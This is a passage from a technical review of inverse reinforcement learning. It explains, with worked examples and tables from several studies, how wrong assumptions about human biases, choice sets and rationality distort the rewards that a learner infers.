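They also simulated a driver who wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 time steps ahead, and the learner knew which. Since a learner that ignores the data has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, the driver with the longest horizon taught it almost nothing:

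| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log losses match those found by counting the rewards consistent with the driver's behavior. Drivers with short horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between the two cars. If two of the four rewards lead to overtaking, observing the driver leaves two candidates and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the average log loss is ¾·ln 3, or 0.824. With a horizon of 7, drivers merged in much the same way under all four rewards.

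The last two columns come from a different learning method, which looks for a single best estimate of the weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. Return is the true reward earned by acting on the estimate, scaled so that the best possible driving scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. At a horizon of 7 the estimate was poor, but acting on it still earned 86% of the possible return. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because it started its search from the true weights and was tested on only one of the four rewards.

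Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations. This would beat learning from rational demonstrations only if the learner had a precise model of how short-sighted the demonstrators were.

### Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume a Boltzmann model with β = 10, whatever the person's actual bias. This did much more damage than any difference between biases had made when the learner knew the person's bias. In some cases the log loss was higher than the prior's, so the learner would have done better to ignore the data. The wrong model also did great harm in the driving task.

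In the icy grid, for example, there is one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead can't see the top reward from the start, so they go to the bottom. A Boltzmann demonstrator would go there only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, so the learner infers that the two rewards are close in size.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the learner considers two candidates. In the first, the rewards are equal, and the learner expects a Boltzmann person to go to the bottom 50% of the time. In the second, the top reward is much larger, and the learner expects a Boltzmann person to go to the bottom 10% of the time. The second is true, but the short-sighted person always goes to the bottom, so each trip multiplies the odds against the truth by five. The log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.8 after one trip and 4.8 after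 three.

Chan and colleagues don't report whether the damage in the actual experiment also grew with the amount of data. They give no separate wrong-model results for 3, 15 and 30 steps, and they don't state in the text or the caption which length they used.

For the biases where the wrong model scored worse than the prior, misspecification mattered more than having very little data. With the correct model, even a three-step demonstration has an average log loss of at most 4.16, so a learner with that model would have done better with three steps than the learner with the wrong model did, however many steps it had.

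The result depends partly on the fixed β. At β = 0, the Boltzmann model predicts the same random behaviour under every reward, so the learner never updates its prior. A β between 0 and 10 would have made the learner less confident in its wrong conclusions.

A roughly correct model may be enough. When the learner assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, either a low discount factor for someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead or the reverse. Chan and colleagues found these improvements "in many cases", but not all.

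### Small errors in the human model

Hong and colleagues tested their theorem that the policy divergence bounds the reward error. They began with a demonstrator that followed the learner's model exactly, then gradually increased the bias.

The first tests used three gridworlds of eight by four cells. The demonstrator could reach a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The only unknown was the value of the goal, which the learner estimated by choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4.

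Hong and colleagues' worlds were small enough for them to calculate exactly how often the demonstrator would be in each state and take each action. They used these proportions in place of recorded demonstrations, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The sampling error is therefore zero, and any error in the reward comes from the human model.

They tested two biases:

- **Wrong dynamics.** The demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and heads for the goal even when the route is dangerous. A learner that assumes they know the risk should overestimate the goal's value.
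- **Myopia.** The demonstrator's discount factor is too low, so they prefer the waypoint. The learner should underestimate the goal's value.

In all three worlds, a small policy divergence went with a small squared error in the reward. The error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The range of candidates may explain some of this flattening, because the learner can't put the goal above 4, so overestimating it can't produce a squared error above 1.

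In one world, the reward error rose especially quickly as the demonstrator's beliefs about slipping became less accurate. The policy divergence also rose quickly there, so it predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistaken belief did. The same mistake can change behaviour a lot in one environment and hardly at all in another.

The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The only unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values. Hong and colleagues averaged the results over ten datasets of 10,000 observations each. In one version, the demonstrator misjudged how strongly the thrusters accelerate the craft and didn't travel far enough to reach the pad. In the other, the demonstrator was a partly trained neural network, which represented a person still learning the game. In both versions,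 the reward error was again small when the divergence was small.

### How both findings can be true

One difference between the two papers is the size of the biases. Hong and colleagues included biases close to zero, where a bound like theirs guarantees a small reward error. Some of the biases in Chan and colleagues' simulations were large enough to send the simulated person to a different reward altogether. In both papers, the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the human model does.

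The papers also measure error differently, and this can make the same mistake look trivial or disastrous. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a goal worth θ and an alternative worth 3. The goal is also worth 3, and the learner considers 64 evenly spaced values of θ from 1 to 4. A slight habit adds 0.048 to the log odds of choosing the goal, which is exactly the gap between neighbouring candidates. A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't know about the habit would get approximately these results:

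| Choices observed | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 28 |

The learner's squared error keeps falling and ends near zero. Its log loss also falls at first, but rises above the prior's after about 13,000 choices because the posterior concentrates on a goal value of 3.05 instead of the true value of 3.

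But log loss can't be the whole explanation. In Chan and colleagues' random problems, each reward had only four possible values, so even the closest candidates were far apart, and a very small bias would probably have left the true reward as the best fit. The biases they simulated must have been large enough to make a wrong candidate fit better.

Hong and colleagues also don't report how a learner that ignored the data would have scored, so it's hard to judge whether their largest errors were worse than making no inference. In the gridworlds, guessing the midpoint, 2.5, would give a squared error of 0.25.

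The number of unknowns also matters. Both studies used 64 candidates, but in the gridworlds the candidates were values of a single number, so the learner could err only by setting it too high or too low. In the random problems, each candidate was a combination of three rewards. The learner could explain a biased action by changing any of the three, and could even change which was largest.

More data doesn't correct a wrong human model, so having far more data doesn't explain why Hong and colleagues' errors were small. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, if a wrong reward fit a person's behaviour better than the true one, more observation would only have increased the log loss.

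Chan and colleagues varied both the strength of the bias and the length of the demonstrations, but they report results by length only for a learner that knew the bias. Comparing misspecification directly with sampling error would also require results by length for a learner with a wrong human model.

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer, though the learner makes the error on purpose. The demonstrator is an expert, and the learner assumes a planning horizon shorter than the true one. Optimising for the wrong horizon adds error, but it also reduces the error from limited data, because a shorter horizon allows only simpler policies and so makes overfitting less likely. The shorter horizon often gave better results, especially when demonstrations were scarce. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a slightly wrong discount factor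 can be disastrous, because the theorem concerns the worst case with unlimited data.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Hong and colleagues stopped training their simulated player partway, before collecting its demonstrations, so its skill stayed fixed throughout the data. A real beginner improves while giving demonstrations, so the early and late ones come from different policies.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who improve with experience. Each starts by valuing every action at zero, chooses actions according to the Boltzmann model, and updates the values after each trajectory using the rewards received. The learner can account for this improvement by simulating the same process for every candidate reward.

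They used a similar icy grid with 25 candidate rewards, so an even prior gives the true reward a probability of 4%. When the learner wrongly assumed that an improving demonstrator had a fixed policy, the true reward's average probability was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The result was similar when the learner expected improvement from a demonstrator whose policy was fixed. The learner learned almost nothing in either case, even though trajectories of up to 100 steps gave it far more data than in Chan and colleagues' random problems.

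A learner can give the true reward a slightly higher average probability than the prior does and still have a worse log loss. If it gave the true reward 10% in half the runs and 0.01% in the other half, the average would be 5%, but the log loss would be 5.8, compared with 3.2 for the prior.

Unlike a fixed habit, this kind of misspecification can fade with time. Giles and Chan also calculated what the learner would infer from each trajectory alone. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading, and later ones became more useful as the demonstrator settled into the policy that the learner assumed. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common approach of letting people practise before data collection begins.

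Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved that the error does disappear eventually under certain conditions. They assume that the person chooses by the Boltzmann model with a known β, using estimates of the reward that converge to the truth. The learner ignores this improvement. It counts how often the person has taken each action, and picks the reward whose Boltzmann probabilities equal those frequencies:

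R(a) = (1/β)·(log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + constant

Here p(a) is the share of choices that went to action a. The error comes from the limited number of choices and from the person's own early mistakes. If the person's total error over T choices grows like √T, the bound on the learner's average error has a sampling term proportional to √(log T / T) and a term for the person's mistakes proportional to 1/√T. Both terms shrink to zero as T grows, the sampling term slightly more slowly.

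With enough data, treating a demonstrator who is still learning as if they had finished is harmless in this setting. The amount of data needed could be very large, because both terms are divided by the probability of the rarest action. Giles and Chan's demonstrators might also never have settled on the Boltzmann policy, since they could fail to explore some options.

A learner that correctly models how a demonstrator improves can learn more than it would from an expert. Giles and Chan give the example of two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana. If each button is equally likely to produce either fruit, an expert has no reason to prefer one button, and their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner doesn't know the odds, so if they press a button, get an apple and then press the same button again, they probably like apples.

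Giles and Chan found the same effect in a problem they designed so that a demonstrator with a fixed policy would behave identically under all four candidate rewards. After 500 trajectories, the learner had found the true reward from an improving demonstrator with β = 5 but had learned nothing from the fixed one. In the icy grid, improving demonstrators could be more informative than fixed ones at β = 2, but fixed ones were more informative at β = 10.

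In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for bandit problems, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. An expert picks only the best option, but someone still exploring also reveals how good the others are. If the person explores using a particular kind of rule, which favours options that might still turn out well, the learner can recover all the payoffs given enough data. The less the person explores, the less accurate the estimates can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses changes in behaviour more directly, by looking for the reward that explains each update to the demonstrator's policy.

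These methods require some knowledge of how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that it isn't enough to know that the person's average loss per choice goes to zero. Someone who always picks the first option meets that condition whether it is the only good option or all the options are equally good. With only that information, a method can identify a best option but can't recover the rest of the reward.

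The model of learning doesn't have to be exact, though. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ from 0 to 1 that sets how much the demonstrator relies on the rewards that actually followed an action instead of on current estimates of the next state's value. When the true λ was 0.5, the learner gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. The learner only did as badly as if it had ignored the improvement when the assumed λ was furthest from the true one.

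## Wrong assumptions about the options a person had

Someone who chooses well can mislead a learner just as much as the bad planners in the last section, if they had fewer options than the learner assumes. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper in a shop that sells a cheap pack of peanuts with extra peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive pack in flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack, so they buy it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

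A person's choice set is the set of options they could have chosen from. The Boltzmann model sums over these options in its denominator, so every learner that uses the model has to assume a choice set. This is easy for pairwise comparisons, because the labeller sees exactly two options, but for demonstrations the learner has to guess what else the person could have done.

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely rewards. Under the first, which is true, the cheap pack is worth 1 more to the shopper than the flashy one. Under the second, it is worth 1 less. If the learner assumes that the shopper saw both packs, one purchase of the flashy pack lowers the probability of the true reward from 50% to 27%, and five purchases lower it to below 1%. A learner that correctly assumed the shopper had noticed only the flashy pack would stay at 50%, since the shopper would have bought it under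 either reward.

### Five kinds of mistake

Freedman and colleagues sorted these mistakes by how the learner's assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined. They left out cases where the person chooses something outside the learner's assumed set, because the learner can then detect the error and fall back on some safe behaviour.

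The experiment compared the classes in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. The reward depended on how much lava the route crossed, how many steps it took, and whether it reached a goal in the corner. Episodes lasted at most 35 steps. Each class was tested on six random pairs of choice sets in each gridworld, giving 24 cases per class. One set in each pair was the person's real choice set, and the other was the set the learner wrongly assumed. The simulated person gave one demonstration, the best route in their real set. One learner then updated its beliefs using the real set, and a second learner used the wrong set. Regret here compares the second learner with the first, so it can be negative.

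| Class | The learner's mistake | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out options the person had | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Adds options, including the best one | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Does both, and adds the best one | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

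There is no B1, because a learner that only leaves options out can't have added the best one. The peanut shopper is a case of B2.

B3 is clearly the most dangerous class, but its average is imprecise. The worst case had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases. Without it, the mean would be about 1.1, still well above the other classes. The means for A1, A2 and A3 are indistinguishable from zero with so few cases, and B2's is less than two standard errors above zero.

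Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, so they added a fifth gridworld with a more human mistake. The person assumes that a route has to end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" can mean "end". They never consider a route that avoids the lava and ends elsewhere, and take a long route through lava to the goal. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several and interprets this choice as a deliberate rejection of the safer route. The regret was 0.666, about three times the B2 average, although the person's actual choice set and the one the learner assumed differed by only one route.

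### How a choice can teach the opposite

A learner with a Boltzmann model interprets a choice by comparing it with the alternatives it assumes the person rejected. If the choice is the worst option in the learner's set, every comparison favors the worse option.

Here is a simplified version of an example from the paper, with invented numbers. The person dislikes both lava and long walks, and can take only two routes, both bad:

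- Route P takes 30 steps, 10 of them in lava.
- Route Q takes 30 steps, 12 of them in lava.

The person chooses P. Suppose, as in B2, that the learner assumes the person could also have taken route R, which has 20 steps, 10 of them in lava. The learner correctly infers from the choice of P over Q that the person dislikes lava, but wrongly infers from the choice of P over R that they like long walks.

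In B3, the learner might leave out Q and add both R and route S, which takes 18 steps and avoids lava. Now P is the longest route in the set, and no other route crosses more lava. The learner infers that the person likes long walks and lava, when the person dislikes both.

In B2, route Q keeps the learner from inferring the opposite of the truth, because Q is worse than P. Freedman and colleagues point out that a B2 learner always has a comparison like this if the person had at least two options of different value. The peanut shopper noticed only one pack, so in that example the learner infers the opposite of the truth even in B2.

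### Why the errors in A1 and A2 cancel

Suppose a larger choice set Y contains a smaller set X, both include the best route, and the person picks the same route c from either. R(X, c) is the true reward a learner earns if it assumes the person's options were X and sees them pick c. R(Y, c) is the true reward it earns if it assumes Y instead.

If the person has Y and the learner assumes X, the mistake is A1 and the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c). If the sets are swapped, the mistake is A2 and the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c), so the two regrets add up to zero. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is therefore zero whenever the two cases are equally likely for every pair of sets.

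This is possible because even a learner with the correct choice set is still quite uncertain after one demonstration, so a wrong set can push a learner's beliefs closer to the truth by luck. The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, which independent random draws would not produce, so the experiment probably used the same pairs in both classes with the roles swapped.

The cancellation matters little in practice, because designers don't make the two mistakes equally often. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) note in *I Know What You Meant* that existing methods usually assume a person could have given any demonstration the robot is physically able to perform. That assumption can add options the person didn't have, but it never leaves out any they did have.

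### More than one demonstration

Freedman and colleagues' experiment can't show how these errors change with the amount of data, because every case had only one demonstration. It also can't show whether the wrong choice set did more harm than the shortage of data, because both learners had the same shortage, so comparing them doesn't measure its effect.

It is possible to work out roughly what more demonstrations would do. Suppose the person really follows the Boltzmann model, so that they sometimes pick worse options, and their choice set stays the same:

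- **A1.** The person eventually picks an option the learner left out. If the learner ignores those choices, the rest are still sound evidence, because in the Boltzmann model the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The error shrinks like sampling error, provided that the remaining options are varied enough to reveal the reward.
- **A2.** The person never picks the added options, so the learner becomes increasingly sure that they are bad. They really are worse than the best option, so the learner will often act well in the same environment. But it exaggerates how bad they are, and this may matter elsewhere.
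- **A3.** Choices outside the learner's set reveal what it left out. The added options still cause the same exaggeration as in A2.
- **B2.** Each demonstration looks like another rejection of the best option, so the learner becomes more confident in the wrong reward, as with the peanuts.
- **B3.** The person may eventually pick an option the learner left out. Adding it to the set turns the mistake into B2, which is milder but still gets worse with data.

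A person who always picks their best option, like the one in the experiment, would repeat the same demonstration every time, so the learner would never discover any omission.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with more data. It simulates a driver who tends to overlook patches of ice and so sees no reason to go round them. Given 100 trajectories, a learner that assumed full attention tried to explain the driving by a liking for ice between traffic cones, along with random errors and a different discount factor. Even its best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the driver had used about equally. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, so it doesn't show how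 common the failure is.

A learner can use repeated choices to correct the mistake if it estimates the choice set as well as the reward. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, explain that someone who keeps buying one of the same two brands probably considers only those two. They prove that as few as three choices per person can be enough to recover how choice sets and preferences are distributed in a population. The result requires that people's choice sets stay fixed, that people sometimes choose each option they consider, and that there aren't too many possible choice sets.

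The second requirement is a problem for demonstrations, because people teaching a robot avoid showing it bad behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if β is 5, someone who can either tilt a mug or flip it over has at most a 29% chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations.

### Assuming too much or too little

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that robots deliberately underestimate the set of options a person had. In their main example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that they spill at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have spilled none infers that they wanted to spill it.

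If a person always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates the set of options the person had can become certain of the wrong reward. If it underestimates the set, the worst outcome is that it learns nothing. This happens, for example, when the robot assumes the demonstration was the only option, because every reward then explains the demonstration equally well.

The method starts with the person's own demonstrations and adds versions that are slightly perturbed, need less joystick input, or need fewer changes of input. These alternatives would usually spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

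In a test of this, ten students each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. In one task, they carried coffee with a robot arm that also tilted the cup when it moved sideways. In another, they had to stack a marker while the software added noise to the arm's movements. In the third, they had to reach a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the robot's hand. From the same demonstrations, the new method produced lower reward error and lower regret than both a method that allowed any trajectory and one that used only perturbed versions of the demonstrations. The students also preferred the new method.

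The study shows that the assumed choice set can matter a lot when there are only a handful of demonstrations. But all three tasks prevented people from demonstrating what they wanted, which is when overestimating their options does the most harm. The study included no one who could do the task well, or who actually wanted to pour the coffee out.

Freedman and colleagues instead suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But their results partly support assuming a small one. A learner that starts in B3 and adds all the person's options it had left out ends up in B2, with a mean regret of 0.228. If it instead removes every option the person lacked, it ends up in A1, with a mean regret of 0.04, though removing only some of them can leave it in B3. Underestimating the choice set is therefore better if the designer knows some options that were definitely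 within the person's reach. Otherwise, a large set avoids the worst class but risks B2.

The papers' findings about confidence also conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that overestimating the choice set makes a learner overconfident, and their simulations showed the same effect. Freedman and colleagues found that learners in A2, which overestimate the choice set, tended to be underconfident, while learners in A1 tended to be overconfident.

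The proof assumes that the person never makes mistakes, so adding an option can only rule rewards out. With a Boltzmann person, adding an option can also weaken the evidence for the leading reward. Suppose the chosen option is worth 1 and the alternative 0 under one reward, and the reverse under another. With β = 1, the choice gives the first reward a probability of 73%. If the learner adds a third option worth 1 under the first reward and −3 under the second, that probability falls to 61%, because the person could easily have picked the third option if the first reward were true.

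Economists have long known that a subset of the options a person really had can be enough to estimate their preferences. In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain that this follows from the same property that makes A1 mild, which is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options. They suggest building such subsets from each person's past purchases.

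But *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) points out that the estimates generally need a correction that depends on how the researcher builds the subset. No correction is needed if the researcher would have been equally likely to build the same subset whichever of its members the person had chosen. Crawford and colleagues accepted that their original condition was wrong, and their *Correction* (2022) requires the subsets to be symmetric.

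Jonnavittula and Losey's sets probably fail this test. Each set consists of a demonstration and simpler or noisier versions of it, and starting from one of the noisier versions would produce a different set. Even if someone moved the arm with no preference, the robot would tend to infer that they preferred whatever distinguishes their movement from those versions.

### Bias in estimates from shoppers' choices

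Economists' standard model of consumer choice is the Boltzmann model, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features such as price. Their studies use far more data than the robot experiments, and some report both the bias and the sampling error.

Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. The options had only one feature, and its true weight was 2. The learner assumed that everyone always had all five options. The last column of the table below scales the measured sampling spread to 100 choices, using the rule that the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices.

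| People with options missing | Bias in the weight | Spread, 10,000 choices | Approximate spread, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 10% lack one option | −0.223 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| 30% lack one option | −0.525 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 30% lack three options | −1.139 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

When one person in ten lacks one option, the bias exceeds the sampling error after about 90 choices. In the last two rows, it does so after fewer than ten.

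Because the options were missing at random, people who couldn't have their favourite looked as if they chose carelessly, and the estimated weight moved towards zero. With only one feature, this has the same effect as underestimating β and doesn't change which option the learner ranks highest. Options missing for a systematic reason can cause worse errors.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) tested this in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* with 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore, for a total of 7,450. Each screen showed a random subset of ten goods, usually two to seven of them, at random prices. Expensive goods were more likely to appear. The students had a reason to choose carefully, because they received the good from one of their choices, plus $25 minus its price.

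With the real choice sets, the estimated weight on price was −0.173 per dollar. Assuming that students could always choose from all ten goods changed the estimate to −0.054 (standard error 0.003). The students often bought expensive goods because they often saw them, which made them appear not to mind high prices much under this assumption. The model also ranked one rarely shown good far below the reference good, although the students preferred the rarely shown one.

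The gap between the two estimates is about 40 times the standard error. Even with only 100 choices, the standard error would be roughly 0.026, less than a quarter of the gap. (The students' true preferences are unknown, so the comparison takes the estimate with the real choice sets as correct.)

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also estimated the choice sets from the purchases alone. If people consider everything, a higher price for A affects demand for B exactly as much as a higher price for B affects demand for A. If prices also affect what people notice, the two effects differ, and the differences can be used to infer what people noticed. This method gave a price weight of −0.196, much closer to −0.173, but the standard error rose to 0.028. By the same scaling rule, that standard error would equal the simple model's bias at about 400 choices. With fewer choices, the simple model could well give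 the more accurate price weight.

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the real choice sets, so researchers can only compare the results of different assumptions. Crawford and colleagues studied 130,304 snack purchases by 532 British women. The average weight on price was −1.78 if the women were assumed to consider every chocolate bar on sale in that type of shop, and −0.64 if they were assumed to consider only bars they had bought in the previous year. Assuming the larger choice set therefore made people look more sensitive to price, unlike in the bookstore experiment. *Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry* (Goeree, 2008) also found that assuming larger choice sets made buyers look more sensitive to price. Goeree estimated that prices were 19% above production costs, while models that assumed buyers knew about every computer gave a markup a quarter as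 large.

*Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System with Observed and Unobserved Product Characteristics* (2015) reports that ignoring how shoppers form their choice sets can bias the estimated effect of price enough to reverse its sign. The demand curve then slopes upward, as if people bought more of a product because it cost more.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found another reversal among 79,286 people with Medicare drug insurance in the United States, about 94% of whom kept the previous year's plan. A model that assumed they had considered all the plans, about 12 on average, could explain this only if switching was as bad as losing $1,224, and it implied that people liked risk. A model that allowed for inattention estimated that people considered only about two plans a year. It put the cost of switching at $287 and implied that people disliked risk.

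## Misjudged noise, and human models fitted from data

Most of the learners so far used a human model fixed before they saw any data. A learner can instead estimate part of the model from the data. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl did this with students' choice sets, which removed most of the bias but raised the standard error about ninefold. A more flexible human model is less likely to be misspecified, but it has more unknowns to estimate, which adds sampling error.

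### Fitting the rationality coefficient

β is the simplest thing to fit because it is a single number. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out that most earlier work fixed it at 1 or some other convenient value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), they compared a learner that assumed β = 1 with one that fitted β and one that knew the true value.

The simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of cells in four colours. The unknown reward gave each colour a value. The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards, each scaled so that the squares of its four values added up to 1. Each person gave only five answers, which were demonstrations, pairwise comparisons or "e-stops", where the person chooses the moment to halt a robot.

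To fit β, the researchers told the person which reward to pursue and collected five answers, repeating this for four different rewards. Since only β was unknown, the learner selected the value that made the answers most probable. It then used this β to interpret five answers about an unknown reward.

The score was regret, scaled so that 0 means acting as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than acting at random. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the learner with the fitted β had far lower regret than the default learner and did about as well as the learner that knew the true β. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, all three had similar regret.

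The reported errors in the fitted β average 0.05 to 0.06, in units that the paper doesn't define. They seem too low for a β fitted from comparisons. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of at least a third of β for 20 comparisons, even if the pairs are ideally chosen. But an error of that size does little harm, because the damage comes from values of β that are several times too high.

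### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose A is better than B by 2, and the labeller is so careless (β = 0.2) that they choose A only 60% of the time. The learner thinks this reward is as likely as another, under which B is better by 0.5. The labeller chooses A three times out of five, as one would expect. What the learner concludes depends on the β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Probability of the true reward |
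|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 54% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.15% |

At β = 3, someone with the true reward would choose B only about once in 400 tries, so two choices of B would be almost impossible. Under the false reward, each choice of A still has a probability of 18%. The learner therefore becomes nearly certain that B is better, although the labeller chose A more often. If the learner underestimates β, it stays close to its starting belief.

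If a person picks the best of k options, that choice has a probability of at least 1/k under the true reward, whatever β the learner assumes. If they pick an option that is worse than the best by g, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−β·g) under the true reward, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. With a high enough β, a single mistake can therefore almost rule out the true reward.

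Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every assumed β. This isn't true in general, because a reward that exaggerates the advantage of the chosen option makes that choice even more probable. Their proof compares the options under one reward instead of comparing different rewards. The weaker statement about 1/k is enough to explain the asymmetry.

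Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β only rescales the reward assumes that the learner can choose a reward of any size, so it does not contradict these findings. In the example, a learner that assumes β = 1 could explain the labeller's choices perfectly with a reward that makes A better by 0.4 instead of 2, but neither of its two candidates does this. In the grid experiment, too, all the candidates had the same overall size, so the learner could explain careless choices only by changing the relative values of the colours.

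Underestimating β left regret unchanged but raised the squared error of the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the extra error to differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour. Averaging probably contributes too, because a learner that underestimates β spreads its belief over many candidate rewards that point in different directions, and their average is smaller than any one of them.

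Fitting β took 20 extra answers for every five that the learner used to infer the reward. The paper doesn't test whether a learner with a default β would have done better with 20 more answers about the unknown reward. If β is far too high, more answers may not help. In the example, a learner that assumes β = 1 becomes more confident in the wrong reward as the labeller keeps choosing A 60% of the time.

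### Fitting β to people with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people three of the biases from Chan and colleagues' study: myopia (a low discount factor), the extremal bias and optimism. The people followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but applied it to values distorted by the bias. Only the "oracle" learner, which was given the exact bias, had the correct human model.

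For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias. When people had both biases, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle, with standard errors of around 0.1. This is probably because many of a short-sighted person's choices look careless to someone who counts all the later rewards, and a lower β makes the learner infer less from those choices.

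A lower default β can give the learner part of this benefit without fitting anything. When the researchers lowered the default from 1 to 0.5, the default learner came closer to the other two for short-sighted demonstrators. When they raised it to 5, the learner fell further behind. They advise erring on the low side if there is no good estimate of β.

Fitting β did not help with optimism. Regret rose as people became more optimistic or more pessimistic, and it rose about equally for the default and the fitted learner. Even for the other two biases, the fitted learner often did much worse than the oracle. For short-sighted people, fitting helped substantially with comparisons too, though only over a narrower range of discount factors, and it barely helped with e-stops. (A small user study, described in the next section, also found a gain for demonstrations.)

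These failures could come from having too few calibration answers or from the Boltzmann model itself. To find out which, Ghosal and colleagues removed the sampling error in β as Hong and colleagues did, by using each biased person's exact action probabilities instead of recorded choices, and fitted β for many rewards. The best-fitting β was almost the same for every reward under myopia but varied more under optimism, so a value calibrated on some rewards would be wrong for others, however many calibration answers the learner had.

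For one true reward, they also measured the KL divergence between the biased person's behaviour and the Boltzmann model's predictions under many other rewards. All the rewards fitted about equally badly when the person was very optimistic or very pessimistic, and about equally well when the person had a discount factor of 0.1. In both cases the learner has little evidence to tell the rewards apart.

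In the second case, the fitted learner does worse than the oracle even though calibration seems to have succeeded. The model predicts behaviour closely, and its β carries over from one reward to another. With the extremal bias, too, the fitted β was most stable at bias strengths where the learner fell short of the oracle.

β also affects which questions are worth asking. If people are reliable, demonstrations are the most informative, because the person chooses from a huge number of possible routes. If people are careless, most of those routes reveal little, and a well-chosen comparison between two options is better. In one test, the simulated people had a β of 10 for comparisons, 1 for e-stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A learner that assumed 1 for all three often asked for the wrong kind of answer, and correcting β for the choice of question mattered a lot.

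### Learning the whole planning rule

A fitted β can only describe how reliable someone is, so it can't represent, for instance, a tendency to underestimate risk. Shah and colleagues tried using a neural network to learn the entire rule that turns a person's reward into actions.

The network takes a map and a reward as input and gives the probability of each action in each square. It is a value iteration network, whose repeated layers imitate the repeated Bellman updates of a planner but whose weights can be adjusted to imitate a biased one. The learner can hold the reward fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward. Without further assumptions this runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, so the paper tests two ways round it:

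- **Algorithm 1** relies on tasks where the reward is known. The learner trains the network on those, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. This is the same idea as calibrating β, with a whole network in place of one number.
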